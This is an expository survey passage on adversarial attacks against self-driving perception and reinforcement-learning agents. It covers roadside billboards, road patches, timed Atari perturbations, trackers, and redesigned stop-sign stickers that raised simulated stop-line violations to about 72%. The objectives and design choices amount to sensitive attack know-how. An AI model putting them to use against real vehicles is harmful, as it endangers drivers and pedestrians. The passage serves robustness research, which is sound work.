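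But injecting a recording removes one of the car's main chances to recover. The lane detections did not depend on where the Camry went, so the network could not correct the path as the car drifted, although the controller still used the car's actual speed and steering angle. The recording came from a simulation in which the attack had succeeded despite such corrections, so the test is realistic only if the real car and network would have behaved like the simulated ones. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the complete attack on a real vehicle, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph.

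An attacker can also inject the error earlier, into the camera frames before the network processes them. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) did this by adding patches to the frames inside OpenPilot on a 2020 Lexus. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another vehicle, the patches changed the predicted distance by 16.2 metres on average. The experiment tested the network on a real car, but not whether a printed pattern would still work when captured by the camera.

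### Maximising steering error on recorded frames

Attacks on end-to-end driving models don't need a lane-bending objective if the network returns the steering angle directly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, used this to compute pictures for roadside billboards. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, calls it the first attempt to attack end-to-end driving models with adversarial patches. The optimisation is

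maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ) over Δ

Here xᵢ is a recorded frame, Aᵢ the correct steering angle, f the network and L the steering error. The function pᵢ draws the perturbation Δ where the billboard appears in frame i. The same picture has to work in every frame, but a change that strengthens the attack in one frame may weaken it in another. The method therefore uses each frame to update only the pixels that most affect its steering angle. If two frames give different values for the same pixel, one option is to choose the value that most improves the overall result.

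For the physical test, a person drove past a plain billboard at 10 mph while a camera recorded the approach. The researchers computed a picture from the video, put it on the billboard and drove past again at 20 mph. They then ran the steering networks on the new recording. The average steering error ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. In digital tests, it reached 41.93°.

The effect depended on how much the network used the roadside. A network trained on images cropped to the road surface had the smallest digital errors, between 0.44° and 25.01° depending on the scene. Zhou and colleagues also credit its dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training.

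To relate steering error to motion, Zhou and colleagues estimate how far the car leaves its path as

distance = speed × time × sin(steering error)

At 40 mph, the formula gives a sideways movement of 1 metre for a steering error of 16.24° lasting 0.2 seconds. It treats the error as an immediate change in the direction of travel, but in the driving data used to train one of the networks, the angle is that of the steering wheel. With the steering ratio of 15 and wheelbase of 2.7 metres from the earlier example, the bicycle model gives a sideways movement of only about 4.5 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and about 1.1 metres after a full second. This separate calculation uses assumed vehicle dimensions, but it suggests that the duration of the error matters much more than the paper's threshold implies.

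No network steered a car in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues report having no autonomous vehicle, and they tried to compensate by including recordings of abnormal driving in the optimisation. The optimisation therefore covers some of the views that a misled car would record, but the recordings can't show which views would follow from a particular error, or whether the network would steer back.

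Later work used similar scores. *PhysGAN* (2020) generates roadside signs that look almost unchanged to people and reports average steering errors of up to 19.17°. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) also lists a 2020 paper by Pavlitskaya and colleagues on the feasibility and suppression of patch attacks on end-to-end vehicle control. Attacks that maximise steering error on recorded frames need less computation because they require no model of the vehicle's motion, but their scores do not measure the path the vehicle would take.

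### A billboard that follows the car

A fixed picture cannot respond if the car corrects its steering. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, gave the attacker that ability in CARLA. Their simulated billboard has a camera that estimates the position and heading of the approaching car, and it changes its picture accordingly. The attacker chooses a path for the car and works out the steering angle needed at each point. The picture M then minimises

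E[|N(T(f_p(C, M))) − s|] + R(M)

N is the driving network, and s is the steering command the attacker wants. The function f_p inserts the picture into the camera image C as it would appear from position p. T is a random change in placement, blur or lighting, and R penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. If s is −20% of full steering and the network returns −60%, the objective counts the extra 40 percentage points as an error, whereas an attack that maximises steering error would count them as a success.

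The researchers compute a picture for the starting position, find where the car goes in response, and add that new position to the set of positions. They repeat this until the pictures steer the car along the chosen path. The method serves the same purpose as Sato and colleagues' motion model, but it also lets the attacker vary the perturbation over time.

On a straight road, a sequence of pictures made the car move to the wrong side, while a single picture failed. The same sequence worked in heavy rain with traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. On a right turn, one picture was enough to make the car go straight, in normal light and at dusk. These results are more notable because the driving network had learned to recover from mistakes. But they are individual demonstrations, and Patel and colleagues give no success rate over many roads or starting positions.

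*Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) presents a journal version of the attack, also tested in CARLA. The highway billboard described in an announcement from NYU Tandon, the researchers' engineering school, was in the simulator.

The three attacks make different assumptions about the attacker and the loop:

| | DeepBillboard | Dirty road patch | Adaptive billboard |
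|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A fixed picture beside the road | A fixed pattern on the road | A picture that changes as the car approaches |
| What the attacker knows | The steering network and recordings of the road | The lane-centering software, the car's dimensions and likely speed, and one recording of the road | The driving network and the car's position throughout the approach |
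| Source of later views | Recorded drives | Recorded frames, warped to predicted positions | Positions the car reaches in response to earlier pictures |
| What the attack optimises | Steering error | Slope of the desired path | Closeness to a chosen steering command |
| If the car steers back | The picture stays the same | The pattern stays the same, but its computation included predicted corrections | The billboard can show another picture |
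| Closed-loop test | None | LGSVL | CARLA |

All three attackers have white-box access. Sato and colleagues also assume that the victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead, since another car could hide the patch. Patel and colleagues' attacker can adjust to a different speed, but needs a working camera, a screen and a clear view of the car.

Later research has tested attacks that use changing displays outside a simulator. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) showed adversarial patches on a screen mounted on another moving vehicle to influence an autonomous vehicle's decisions, for instance at intersections. The study trained a separate network to predict how the displayed image would appear in the victim vehicle's camera.

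It is unclear how much an attacker usually gains by adapting. In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023) found that adaptive attacks beat static ones by more than 10% overall at producing the outcome the attacker wanted, and by up to 15% for some classes. The advantage became less clear when they accounted for the chance that the defender would detect the attack.

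## Attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning

Patel and colleagues' billboard can change its picture at any moment, so its operator has to decide what each picture should make the car do. Researchers had studied such decisions since 2017, mostly with agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, usually with the game's points as rewards. Games are convenient for testing because they run quickly and each action changes the next image. Researchers usually measured an attack by how many points the agent lost over a whole game, so these tests were closed-loop from the start.

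### Perturbing every frame

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three algorithms. The first, deep Q-network (DQN), trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The other two, TRPO and A3C, train a network that returns a probability for each action. Every agent received the last four frames, in greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels.

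The fast gradient sign method needs a correct answer to move away from, but a game frame has no label. Huang and colleagues treated the agent's own favourite action a\* as correct and perturbed each frame x to increase the loss

L = −log π(a\* | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes x. For DQN agents, the researchers converted the Q-values into probabilities, because always choosing the action with the highest Q-value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The method assumes that the agent plays well and does not account for what happens after the action.

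In many cases, a perturbation of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced the agent's score by at least half. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. The change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format removes it. An attacker would have to add it directly to the network's numerical input, and could not produce it by placing something in front of an 8-bit camera.

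Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change to each pixel. With 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 input values and an average change of 0.001, the total change allowed is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For the same ε, these attacks lowered scores the most. They are also closer to what a physical object can do, since they change a few pixels by a large amount.

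Transfer attacks, which used perturbations computed on another agent, did less damage than white-box attacks and were weakest when that agent had been trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they lowered the score significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. The researchers suggested that paint on a road might confuse a lane-following policy in the same way, and Boloor and colleagues later tested this idea in CARLA.

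### Choosing which frames to attack

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) attacked an A3C agent playing Pong by perturbing only some of the frames it saw. Timing matters because the agent can move its paddle the wrong way without losing anything while the ball is at the other end of the screen. Perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per game, was not very effective. A second attack perturbed a frame only if the agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, was above a threshold. It used about 120 frames per game and did much more damage, because it changed the frames in which the agent was close to scoring.

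In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. They reported results for one game and one training algorithm.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose the frames by how strongly the agent preferred one action. An attacker who may strike or wait at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible schedules, about 10³⁰, so the researchers used a simple rule instead of a search:

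attack in state s if c(s) ≥ β, with c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the agent's possible actions, and β is the attacker's threshold. Suppose β is 0.5. If the agent gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then c is 0.88 and the attacker perturbs the frame. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, then c is 0.10 and the attacker leaves the frame unchanged. In each attacked frame, the attacker tries to make the agent take the action that originally had the lowest probability.

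Lin and colleagues tested this strategically timed attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the frames lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

This figure depends on how mistakes affect the game. In Pong, a wrong movement at the right moment loses the point. A car's steering responds more slowly, and, as the lane-centering calculation showed, errors usually have to persist in the same direction to do harm. An attacker who perturbed a quarter of the frames on a road would probably need most of them to be consecutive. The rule also measures how sure the agent is of its action, which only roughly indicates how much harm a mistake would do.

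### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to make the agent reach a state that the attacker had picked, which they called the enchanting attack. They trained a network to predict future frames of the game from the current frames and a sequence of actions. The attack then works as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions and predict the final frame that each would lead to.
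2. Keep the 400 sequences whose predicted frames are closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence and perturb the current frame so that the agent chooses that action.
4. Let the game advance one step, then plan again from the new state.

Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover when a perturbation fails. The prediction network needs no information about the agent, although computing the perturbation does. (A defender can also use frame prediction, to detect frames that do not fit the preceding ones.)

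The paper's abstract gives a success rate of more than 70%, but in the detailed results this rate applies only to three of the five games and to targets up to about 40 steps ahead. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

The targets were also fairly easy. Lin and colleagues generated each one by playing random actions from the starting point, so some sequence of actions could reach it, and they didn't select targets that were dangerous for the agent. Boloor and colleagues' hijacking attack had a similar aim and succeeded much less often, but it used fixed lines on a road and could not replan.

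### The state-adversarial decision process

These attacks use rules of thumb to choose when to strike or which action to cause. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally defined the best possible attack. The definition starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states s, actions a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

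The state-adversarial version adds an attacker ν, who replaces the true state with a false observation:

ŝ = ν(s), with ŝ in B(s)

a is drawn from π(a | ŝ)

s′ is drawn from p(s′ | s, a)

The set B(s) contains the observations that the attacker may present in state s, such as all those within a pixel budget. The agent acts on the false observation ŝ, but the next state depends on the true state s. In Pong, for example, a perturbed frame can make the ball appear lower, but the game still moves the ball from its real position.

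For a fixed policy, the lowest total reward that an attacker can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The attacker judges each false observation by the immediate reward and the rewards that can follow if the attack continues. Repeatedly applying the equation to any initial guess for V leads to the correct values.

Zhang and colleagues proved that finding this attacker is a reinforcement-learning problem. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. A best attacker therefore exists under the same conditions as a best policy in an ordinary decision process, and it need not act at random.

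The agent has no such guarantee. The researchers proved that, in some cases, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker can make any of three states look like any other. One agent earns 100 points without an attack but 0 under the worst attack. Another agent, which chooses between its two actions by coin toss, earns 50 either way because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it observes.

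### The largest error may not be the most damaging

An invented example shows how an attacker can do more damage by causing a smaller error now. A car can either go or stop, and there are three states:

- **State 1, open road.** Going earns 1 point and takes the car to state 2. Stopping earns nothing and takes it to state 3.
- **State 2, a level crossing with a train coming.** Stopping earns 1 point and going costs 10. Both lead to state 3.
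- **State 3, the end of the drive.** The car earns nothing more.

The car's policy is to go when it observes state 1 and to stop when it observes state 2 or 3. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and γ is 0.9.

The calculation starts at the end of the drive. In state 2, the attacker does most damage by making the crossing look like open road, so V(2) = −10. In state 1, the options are

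show open road: 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

show the crossing or the end of the drive: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

The most damaging observation in state 1 is therefore the true one, which causes no error. An attacker who maximises the immediate action error makes the car stop on the open road, so it never reaches the crossing.

| Attacker's aim | What the car observes in state 1 | What it observes in state 2 | Total reward |
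|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Open road | Crossing | 1.9 |
| Largest immediate action error | Crossing | Never gets there | 0 |
| Lowest total reward | Open road | Open road | −8 |

Choosing frames by a threshold does not always solve the problem. Without an attack, the car can expect 1.9 points from state 1 and 1 point from state 2. Kos and Song's value threshold would therefore select state 1 whenever it selected state 2, and the attack would stop the car too early. Lin and colleagues' rule would lead to the collision only if the agent were less sure of its action on the open road than at the crossing. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses small grid worlds to make the same general point about attacks that only push an agent away from its preferred action.

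Action error is still a popular surrogate objective because an attacker can compute it from a single frame. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives it some theoretical support:

largest loss of reward ≤ α · D, with α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|

D is the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities, measured by the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). If D is small enough, the attacker can't do much harm. A large D doesn't always mean much harm, since the car in the example changes its action completely in state 1 and loses only 1.9 points.

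The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the agent cannot lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

### Training the attacker

If finding the best attack is a reinforcement-learning problem, an attacker can train a network to solve it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for four simulated walking, hopping and running robots. The attacking network receives the true state and returns a perturbation. It learns from repeated runs of the victim and doesn't need the victim's gradients.

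The researchers compared it with several older attacks, including two from their 2020 paper. One of those two searches for the perturbation that most changes the victim's action. The other first learns to estimate the long-term value of each action, then searches for a perturbation that leads the victim to take a low-value action. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs.

| Robot | No attack | Largest action change | Lowest estimated value | Trained attacker |
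|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Both attacks that considered later rewards did more damage than the one that maximised the change in action. The clearest difference is the negative rewards. Strong older attacks could make a robot stop moving, while the trained attacker made it move in the wrong direction. The comparison somewhat favours the attacks in the last two columns, because the researchers tried several settings for each and reported the most damaging result.

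The same paper shows that the weakness does not come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, the researchers gave the agent an exact table of the best action for each cell. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided almost all of the damage. The worst-case equation above covers such a policy only if its memory counts as part of the state.

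The robots' observations consisted of 11 to 111 numbers, whereas an image contains thousands. Qiaoben and colleagues found attackers trained in this way inefficient for Atari games. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) splits the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, outputs a desired change in the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor" uses gradients to find a perturbation that produces it. An optimal solution to the director's learning problem also gives an optimal attack, but the paper acknowledges that training may not find one in large environments.

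Qiaoben and colleagues instead reverse the game's rewards to train a separate agent to play as badly as possible. They then perturb each frame so that the victim imitates this agent. For DQN victims, the table compares this attack with the best one they tested that only drives the victim away from its normal action.

| Game | No attack | Away from the normal action | Towards the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
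| Qbert | 9,402 | 210 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 80 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 189 | 7 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −21 | −21 |

The simpler attack already removed most of the agent's points in every game, and in Pong it lowered the score to the minimum, so a more complex attack had little room to reduce scores further. Each score is an average over only five games. The choice of attack could matter more on a road, because two attacks can both change a car's action, but one may make it stop while the other makes it hit a train.

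### What changes for an object fixed in the world

An attacker can change what an agent observes or change the environment itself. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that only changing the environment changes the agent's actual situation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that shares the victim's environment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's actions change the environment and therefore what the victim observes, so the attack works through behaviour instead of altered pixels.

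A sticker or a painted line falls between the two because it physically changes the scene but affects the agent through the camera image. The object p in the loop equations stays the same for the whole drive, so the attacker can't choose a separate false observation for each state, and the minimum in the worst-case equation can no longer be taken separately at each state.

Suppose the attacker can make only one poster, which causes the car in the example to mistake the open road for the crossing and the crossing for the open road. If the poster is visible throughout, the car stops in state 1 and the total reward is 0. If the attacker could hide the poster until the car reached the crossing, the total would be −8.

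The state-adversarial model can still give an upper limit on the damage a fixed object can do. If B(s) includes every image that a permitted object could produce in state s, no fixed object can do more harm than the best state-by-state attacker, because the attacker could always imitate it. But the experiments with games and robots used small perturbation budgets, which a visible patch would exceed in the pixels it covers. Their results therefore set no limit for patches, including those researchers have tested against robot policies.

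Other assumptions also fail on a road. The best attacker needs to know the true state at every step, but a sticker cannot measure the car's position or speed. Training an attacker also takes many runs of the victim or a close copy. Qiaoben and colleagues trained agents to play badly, using a million steps per Atari game, which at 10 frames per second would be nearly 28 hours of driving. Kos and Song found that a perturbation can be reused for ten frames, but this does not show that a fixed roadside object would work, because they added the perturbation to the same pixels each time and an object's place in the image shifts as the camera moves.

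The attacker can still choose where to put the object. A patch just before a bend affects the frames in which a steering error may matter most, much as a timed attack does in a game. To choose well, the attacker has to score each position over a whole drive, because a patch that causes the largest steering error in one frame may only make the car slow down before it reaches the dangerous part of the road.

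## How the rest of the driving system cancels or passes on perception errors

In a modular car, a wrong detection has to pass through a tracker, a planner and a controller before it changes how the car moves. Many end-to-end driving models also have a controller and some hand-written rules after the network. These parts can cancel a perception error, pass it on, or make it last longer than the attack. A game-playing agent, by contrast, turns each frame directly into an action, so changing its output changes its next move.

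### Component-level and system-level tests

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving and sorted their experiments into two levels. A component-level test measures only how well the attacked model performs, for instance the share of frames in which a detector misses a sign. A system-level test runs the model with the rest of the driving software in control of a real or simulated car, and measures how the car drives.

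A systematic search by Shen and colleagues, covering the field's first five years (2017 to 2021), found 63 attacks and defences. Researchers had tested 90.5% of them at component level but only 25.4% at system level. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the system-level share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys had found system-level shares of 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition. Shen and colleagues suggest cost as one reason for the low share in driving research, since a research vehicle can cost $250,000 and a simulator needs a lot of modification before it can display an attack.

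### What a tracker does when a box disappears

Detectors make mistakes even without an attacker, so a tracker compares detections across several frames. It predicts where each known object should appear next, usually with a Kalman filter, and matches new detections to these predictions. It starts a track only after the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a match. Until the track is deleted, the planner treats the object as present.

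The driving platform Baidu Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and Autoware, another open-source platform, uses 3 and 5. One tracker from the research literature waits for 40 missed frames. If a sticker hides a sign in a fraction p of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that the next R frames all miss the sign is pᴿ:

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the sign | R = 6 | R = 40 | R = 60 |
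|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% | 30% |

A run of misses can start at any frame, so the chance of one over a whole approach is higher. But the table shows why an attack with a high success rate against a detector may still achieve little. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Yunhan Jia and colleagues, 2020) that even a 98% success rate may not be enough to affect the tracker.

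Stopping a track from forming is easier than deleting one. If the sticker hides the sign in 60% of frames, the chance of four detections in a row is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. An attacker therefore gains most by hiding the sign as soon as the detector could find it.

### The distance at which a stop sign must stay hidden

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

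to stop. If the tracker has no track of the stop sign when the car reaches this distance from the stop line, the car can no longer stop in time, even if it detects the sign in every later frame. The table uses two braking rates from the stop-sign study described below, a gentle one and the maximum.

| Speed | Maximum braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
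| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

A slower car is harder to fool in this way because it can wait to react until it is close to the sign, which then fills more of the picture and is harder to hide.

A sticker that hides a stop sign only at close range may not make the car run the sign. Shen and colleagues tested three stop-sign attacks on their PASS platform, in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The attack from *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. It made the car cross the stop line at 10 mph, but not at any speed from 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never caused a violation, although each could hide the sign for 50 consecutive frames at 10 mph.

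The researchers explain that the tracker had already found the sign from further away, and only the slowest car spent enough time near the sign for the track to expire. For example, a tracker that drops a track after 40 missed frames at 20 frames per second keeps it for two seconds. In that time, a car covers 9 metres at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph.

A simulator rendered these signs, so the researchers also compared detections in the simulator with those from 20 real drives past a printed *ShapeShifter* sign. The average correlation was 0.75, which suggests that detection rose and fell in similar places but does not show that the rates were equal.

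### Five attacks and no violations

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), relied less on rendered images. The researchers printed full-size altered stop signs, placed them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. The camera moved along the driving lane, whereas in earlier studies it had often moved straight towards the sign. They divided the approach into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each one, using at least 400 frames per range.

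The researchers then ran a driving system in the SVL simulator, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the researchers randomly deleted this detection at the miss rate they had measured on the road. For example, if an altered sign had gone undetected in 60% of frames at some distance, each detection at that distance had a 60% chance of being deleted.

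The researchers ran each attack ten times at each speed, 25, 30 and 35 mph. They counted only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Attack | Detector | Frames without a detection | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
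| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks failed at the distances where the car had to detect a sign to stop in time. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still detected the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had established a track of the sign well before the car had to brake.

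The component-level scores also made the attacks look stronger than they were. YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. It missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, and the attack's score was 71.2%, both averaged over the nine ranges, so the sticker accounted for less than 5 percentage points of that score.

Zero violations in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% for that attack and speed. The attack hardly worked on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used a different trained version from the one the sticker was computed for, so the result for that detector is weak evidence. They also deleted each detection independently of the last. Real misses probably come in longer streaks because consecutive frames look almost the same, and the tracker deletes a track only after a long enough streak.

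The result also depends on the braking rate. In another test of the YOLO v5 attack at 35 mph, the car never crossed the line when it could brake at 6.0 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², it crossed in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. At the lower rate, the car has to detect the sign from 36 metres away to stop in time, and at 35 to 40 metres YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign in these settings, so it is unclear how much the sticker contributed.

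### What the redesigned attack changed

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which keeps each attack's loss function but changes how the attack chooses training views. It makes two changes to the distribution of sign sizes used in expectation over transformations.

The first change concerns how often each size appears. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in pixels of

s = f·L / D

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a constant speed, the car covers the same distance between any two frames, but the sign grows slowly when it is far away and quickly when it is near. The number of frames in which the sign has a size close to s is therefore proportional to 1/s².

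A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. The car records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels as while it grows from 50 to 100. An attack that draws sizes uniformly instead trains on twice as many views from the larger range. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* drew only a fifth of its training views from signs narrower than 10% of the picture. Under the 1/s² rule, about 92% of the frames in the paper's size range would show signs that small.

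The second change limits the sign sizes used in training to those seen at distances that affect braking. These run from the braking distance to the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, so the attack doesn't have to work at closer range. In a simulated comparison using RP2, a patch trained on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but only 1.0% at 15 to 20 metres. A patch trained on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid it in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph that can stop in 10 metres has to decide whether to brake while it is still 15 to 20 metres away.

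The researchers printed the new signs, filmed them on the road and repeated the simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | New size distribution only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
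| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 20% | 28% | 72% |

The paper reports that the violation rate "increases by around 70%", which means percentage points, because the average rose from 0% to about 72%. The 10% violation rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required an additional smoothness term. Without that term, the car always stopped in that setting, and the overall average was exactly 70%.

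The two changes together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A tracker would be expected to produce this result, because it turns a gradual rise in missed frames into a sudden loss of the track. At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 missed the redesigned sign in 93% to 100% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car could wait to brake until it was about 10 metres away, and YOLO v5 missed the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, or 42.1% with the smoothness term.

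The original finding of no violations applies to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested a patterned T-shirt that an earlier study had designed to hide pedestrians. The original shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, with rates from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. The redesign raised the average to 82%. They did not test an ordinary shirt for comparison, so some of these collisions may be the detector's own failures, particularly with YOLO v2.

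The redesigned attack still needs white-box access to the detector, and nobody tested the new signs on a real car driving itself. In the simulation, whether the car detected the sign depended only on the measured detection rates, so effects such as a change in viewing angle when the car moves within its lane could not alter detection.

### Route rules and controllers

Attacks on end-to-end driving models should leave fewer chances for correction than stop-sign attacks, because they can change the planned path itself rather than one input to a planner. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their study is useful partly because it comes from a separate group, whereas the survey and the stop-sign study share several authors.

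The attacks targeted three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. The agents ran exactly as their developers had submitted them, with the original network weights, code and settings. Rails predicts driving commands, NEAT predicts waypoints for a PID controller, and TCP predicts both.

TCP and NEAT also have a rule based on satellite positioning. The competition gives each agent a list of target points along its route. If the predicted waypoints point too far from the next target, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target. Suppose the next target is 5° to the right and a patch makes the network aim 40° to the left. If that exceeds the limit, the agent steers 5° right, and the patch has no effect on the steering. The older CARLA drivers that Boloor and colleagues attacked with painted lines sent the network's commands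 straight to the car.

The attacker computes each patch from recordings of several drives through a chosen place. To stop a car that follows waypoints, the patch minimises

A = Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. This pulls the waypoints towards the car, so the controller slows down. For an agent that predicts commands, the patch minimises 1 − b, where b is the braking command from 0 to 1. To steer the car, the patch minimises the weighted squared differences from a speed and a steering angle chosen by the attacker.

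The stopping patches worked on all three agents on a straight road, and none of the cars completed its route. The patches needed accurate colours to work. CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch, so Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on it and displayed its colours as if it were glowing. They also blurred the patch and varied its colours slightly during the optimisation. On TCP, the corrected patch stopped the car in all three trials, but random noise and a patch computed without the lighting correction did not. Lighting effects cannot be switched off for a printed patch, so the experiment does not show whether a real one would work in daylight.

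The researchers tried to push TCP into the opposite lane on the straight road, and to make TCP and NEAT miss a right turn. At first every attempt failed. The patches changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but the steering commands stayed close to normal.

To find out why, the researchers switched off parts of the software:

| Test | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, all rules active | Predicted path changes, car stays in lane | Predicted path changes, car makes the turn |
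| Patch, route rules switched off | Car leaves its lane | Car still makes the turn |
| Constant wrong angle inserted by hand, rules active | Car stays in lane | Car stays in lane |
| Constant wrong angle inserted by hand, rules switched off | Car leaves its lane | Car leaves its lane |

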